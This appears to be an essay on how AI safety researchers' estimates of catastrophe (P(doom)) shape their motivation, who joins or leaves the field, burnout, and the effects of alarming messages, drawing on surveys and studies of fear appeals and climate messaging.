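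A low estimate can make people complacent, especially if it assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem, but it can also encourage them. One forecaster wrote that when his P(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, he thought harder about whether he was doing the most useful work. When it fell from 80% to 60%, he became more confident that his work could succeed. Both changes motivated him, so it would be hard to predict someone's effort from whether their estimate rose or fell.

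### Who joins and who leaves

People who think the problem is trivial have little reason to join the field, and people who think it is hopeless may leave. The researchers who remain are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those who have considered the arguments. If 1,000 people studied the arguments, and 500 put P(doom) at 1%, 400 at 30% and 100 at 99%, the field would probably consist mostly of people from the middle group.

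| Who works in the field | Number | Average P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who studied the arguments | 1,000 | 22.4% |
| Everyone except those at 1% | 500 | 43.8% |
| Only those at 30% | 400 | 30% |

If the optimists never join, the field's average estimate is almost twice the whole group's. If the most pessimistic people also leave, the average falls to 30% and everyone left in the field agrees. An outsider could mistake this for a consensus based on evidence, although nobody has changed their mind.

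Surveys show that safety researchers worry more about AI catastrophe than their colleagues do. Field asked experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But fewer than one in ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship. The survey also can't show whether safety researchers entered the field because they were worried or became worried after entering it.

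The evidence that hopelessness makes people leave the field is only testimony. The commenter who argued for a limit on pessimism mentions one person who left, but Garriga-Alonso left because he thought current methods would be enough.

Selection may distort people's views of their own projects more than their views of the overall risk. Someone can expect humanity to fail and still be convinced that their own method is the best hope. One LessWrong user describes a veteran researcher who believes he has found a breakthrough that will solve alignment. The user is doubtful, because researchers in the field get so little feedback that they can easily fool themselves. Researchers who overrate their own methods are more likely to stay, so the field may be too optimistic about d even if it is too pessimistic about P(doom).

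The field's recent growth doesn't suggest that high estimates have scared off many recruits. Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, according to one 2025 estimate, which is probably too low. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4–7% more recently. It says about 80% of its former fellows still work in AI safety, though many move between temporary posts.

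With so many applicants per place, a more inspiring or alarming message might not produce more researchers. Employers told MATS in interviews in late 2025 that they mainly wanted senior people who could work almost without supervision. The message could still affect who applies, and it could matter more for public campaigns, which have no fixed number of places.

### Distress among people in the field

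Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. The typical respondent reported six kinds of psychological difficulty. 52% said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of them.

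| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Hopelessness was less than half as common as trouble switching off, so overwork may be a bigger problem than despair. The figures combine distress from several causes and don't show how it varies with P(doom). People with difficulties may have been more likely to answer, and those who had already left because of them were probably missing.

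*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a summer residency where the author saw a fair amount of burnout and some isolation. The author was mostly glad of the immersion but thought it made switching off harder for some people.

It isn't clear how much of this distress comes from thinking about extinction. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. An analysis of nine studies of PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%. Junior academics and junior safety researchers share many ordinary problems, such as long hours, competition for status and short contracts. If these cause most of the distress, a two-year contract might help a worried researcher more than a lower P(doom). But some safety jobs are well paid and secure, so the comparison doesn't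 rule out that thinking about extinction also causes distress.

Rodriguez (2026) reports that some respondents became less anxious once they began concrete work on the problem. High estimates may therefore be hardest on people who believe them but have no useful way to act on them.

Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, and that staying afraid for years damages their health, judgement and work. How much this matters depends on how long the work will last. Suppose a frightened researcher produces 1.3 units of work a year for two years, then burns out and produces 0.5 a year. A calmer colleague produces 1 unit every year. The frightened researcher is ahead in total output for the first 3.2 years, but after ten years has produced 6.6 units to the colleague's 10.

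Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 might therefore decide to sprint. But if the work is equally likely to last two years or ten, sprinting produces 4.6 units on average, while a steady pace produces 6. Greenberg would probably also question the 1.3 figure, since he thinks fear worsens people's judgement while they are still working long hours.

### What alarming messages do

In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that AI could cause extinction, then had a longer discussion with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject.

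| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. So a higher estimate of the danger did not, on average, make the audience less willing to support action. Their estimates assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so they could give a higher one without losing faith in attempts to stop the danger.

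The study had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. The expert group was tiny, and only two people in it lowered their estimates. Most importantly for recruitment, nobody recorded whether anyone in the audience later donated, wrote to a politician or changed jobs.

Field's experts hardly changed their opinions after reading warnings about AI, perhaps because they read only short passages or already had firm views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes another experiment with a similar limitation. The researchers compared some participants' views before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe AI risks. Changes in views are easier to measure than changes in behaviour, but a safety organisation that wants recruits needs to know about both.

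A much larger experiment on climate change measured both. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage from a literary text instead.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it also seemed to reduce how much work people did to plant trees. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting on average, and several seemed to reduce it.

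The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of time or patience rather than become discouraged. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages had a positive effect, but the gloomy one wasn't among them. Half of all participants completed all eight pages, which left little room for any message to increase their effort.

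The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change. If messages about AI work the same way, one that encourages worried people to spread the word could turn doubtful people against regulation.

Studies can differ even on which type of message increases effort. In the 63-country experiment, making climate change feel closer seemed to reduce tree planting. A later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, reports that this approach increased motivation to make an effort.

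### Fear and the belief that action works

Research on health campaigns may explain why fear sometimes fails to prompt action. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes a widely used theory in which a frightened person tries to control either the danger or the fear. They are more likely to act if they believe the recommended action works and that they can take it. Otherwise, they may control the fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning. One meta-analysis of campaigns based on this theory found positive effects on behaviour.

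Researchers still disagree about how often fear helps. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics think it makes people defensive and rarely works, while supporters think it improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Much of the evidence concerns attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally made people seek information, recommend vaccination to others and intend to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared a tetanus flipchart with and without a frightening message and found no difference in vaccination rates.

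The theory suggests presenting P(doom) as conditional estimates. "50%" describes a threat but gives no reason to think that anyone can reduce it. Greenblatt estimates a 75% risk of AI takeover if hardly anyone tries to prevent it and a 7% risk with strong international cooperation. Together, these estimates describe a greater threat, but they also show what action could achieve. Presenting the risk this way would probably help only a little. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* draws on 30 meta-analyses, including some on the effect of presenting an action as effective and the audience as able to take it. It finds that such choices make little difference, and nobody can rely on them to work.

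These findings may not apply to AI safety researchers. Someone who reads a leaflet about tetanus can get a vaccine that is known to work, but no single action is known to prevent an AI catastrophe. The climate experiment measured a few minutes of dull work by people who had seen one message, whereas researchers live with an estimate for years, get a salary, and have colleagues who would notice if they stopped trying. The experiments are more relevant to public campaigns, which also use brief messages to reach strangers.

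### Finding motivation without changing the estimate

Yudkowsky suggested that people should aim to improve humanity's odds of survival, even if they expect to die anyway. This is partly a remedy for despair, and it does not require anyone to believe something false. A researcher who thinks survival is very unlikely can still make it slightly more likely, and can take satisfaction in that. Yudkowsky also used the idea to justify resting, on the grounds that he had already contributed a lot.

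Yudkowsky's call to "die with slightly more dignity" may not motivate people who need a realistic hope of winning, and it could discourage readers who had thought the chances were reasonable. His permission to rest also depends on his forecast. If the chance of survival is closer to 50%, as Karnofsky's more hopeful account suggests it could be, people would be easing off when their effort is most valuable. The evidence consists of individual reactions, so it is unknown whether the idea has kept more people working than it has discouraged.

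Rodriguez's gentler method is to think about the scenarios in which her help could make a difference and let herself feel sad about the others. Greenberg adds that it is overconfident to be certain of doom, and that anyone who is less than certain has something to work on. Directing attention this way is risky only if it leads people to forget how unlikely their chosen scenarios are, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about convenient assumptions.

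### Choosing beliefs for their effect

A more direct remedy would be to adopt whatever estimate makes people work best. The main objection is that other people rely on the estimate being honest, and so does the researcher when making later decisions.

People's feelings already affect their estimates without anyone intending it. The campaigner for a pause wrote that her estimate for the worst outcomes had been 20–40% in 2023 and now felt more like 60%. She attributed some of the rise to events, but most of it to feeling scared and powerless every day. She also suspected that some people in AI safety exaggerate the risk because they generally oppose regulation and need near-certain doom to justify an exception. A reader who had spent several years around the field didn't recognise this description, and said people there often argue that even a 1% risk deserves serious attention.

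Hope can also make estimates too optimistic. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) found that American football fans' predictions for their favourite teams remained too optimistic throughout a season, even with plenty of feedback. AI safety researchers want humanity to survive and get almost no feedback on whether it will, so experience is even less likely to correct their optimism.

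Deliberately lowering an estimate could also lead researchers to choose the wrong project. For the small team that had to choose between research and campaigning for a pause, campaigning was better if the risk without a pause was above 33%. If the team believes that the risk is 40% but persuades itself that it is 25%, it will choose research. At a true risk of 40%, a year of research removes 0.08 percentage points of risk, while a year of campaigning does as much good as removing 0.10 points. Optimism would have to make the team 25% more productive to make up for the mistake, or 67% more productive if the true risk is 60%.

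Understating the risk also harms other people's decisions. Suppose half of those who say "20%" mean it, and the rest believe 50% but say 20% to keep everyone's spirits up. A funder who knows this should treat each answer as 35%. The honest researchers then can't convince the funder that they mean 20%. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if good people tell reassuring lies, nobody can learn anything from what good people say, and they lose the ability to coordinate.

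Researchers can look for motivation elsewhere. Greenberg suggests working with a friend, offering yourself a reward or finding an exciting part of the project, and trying these out on small tasks before relying on them for important ones.
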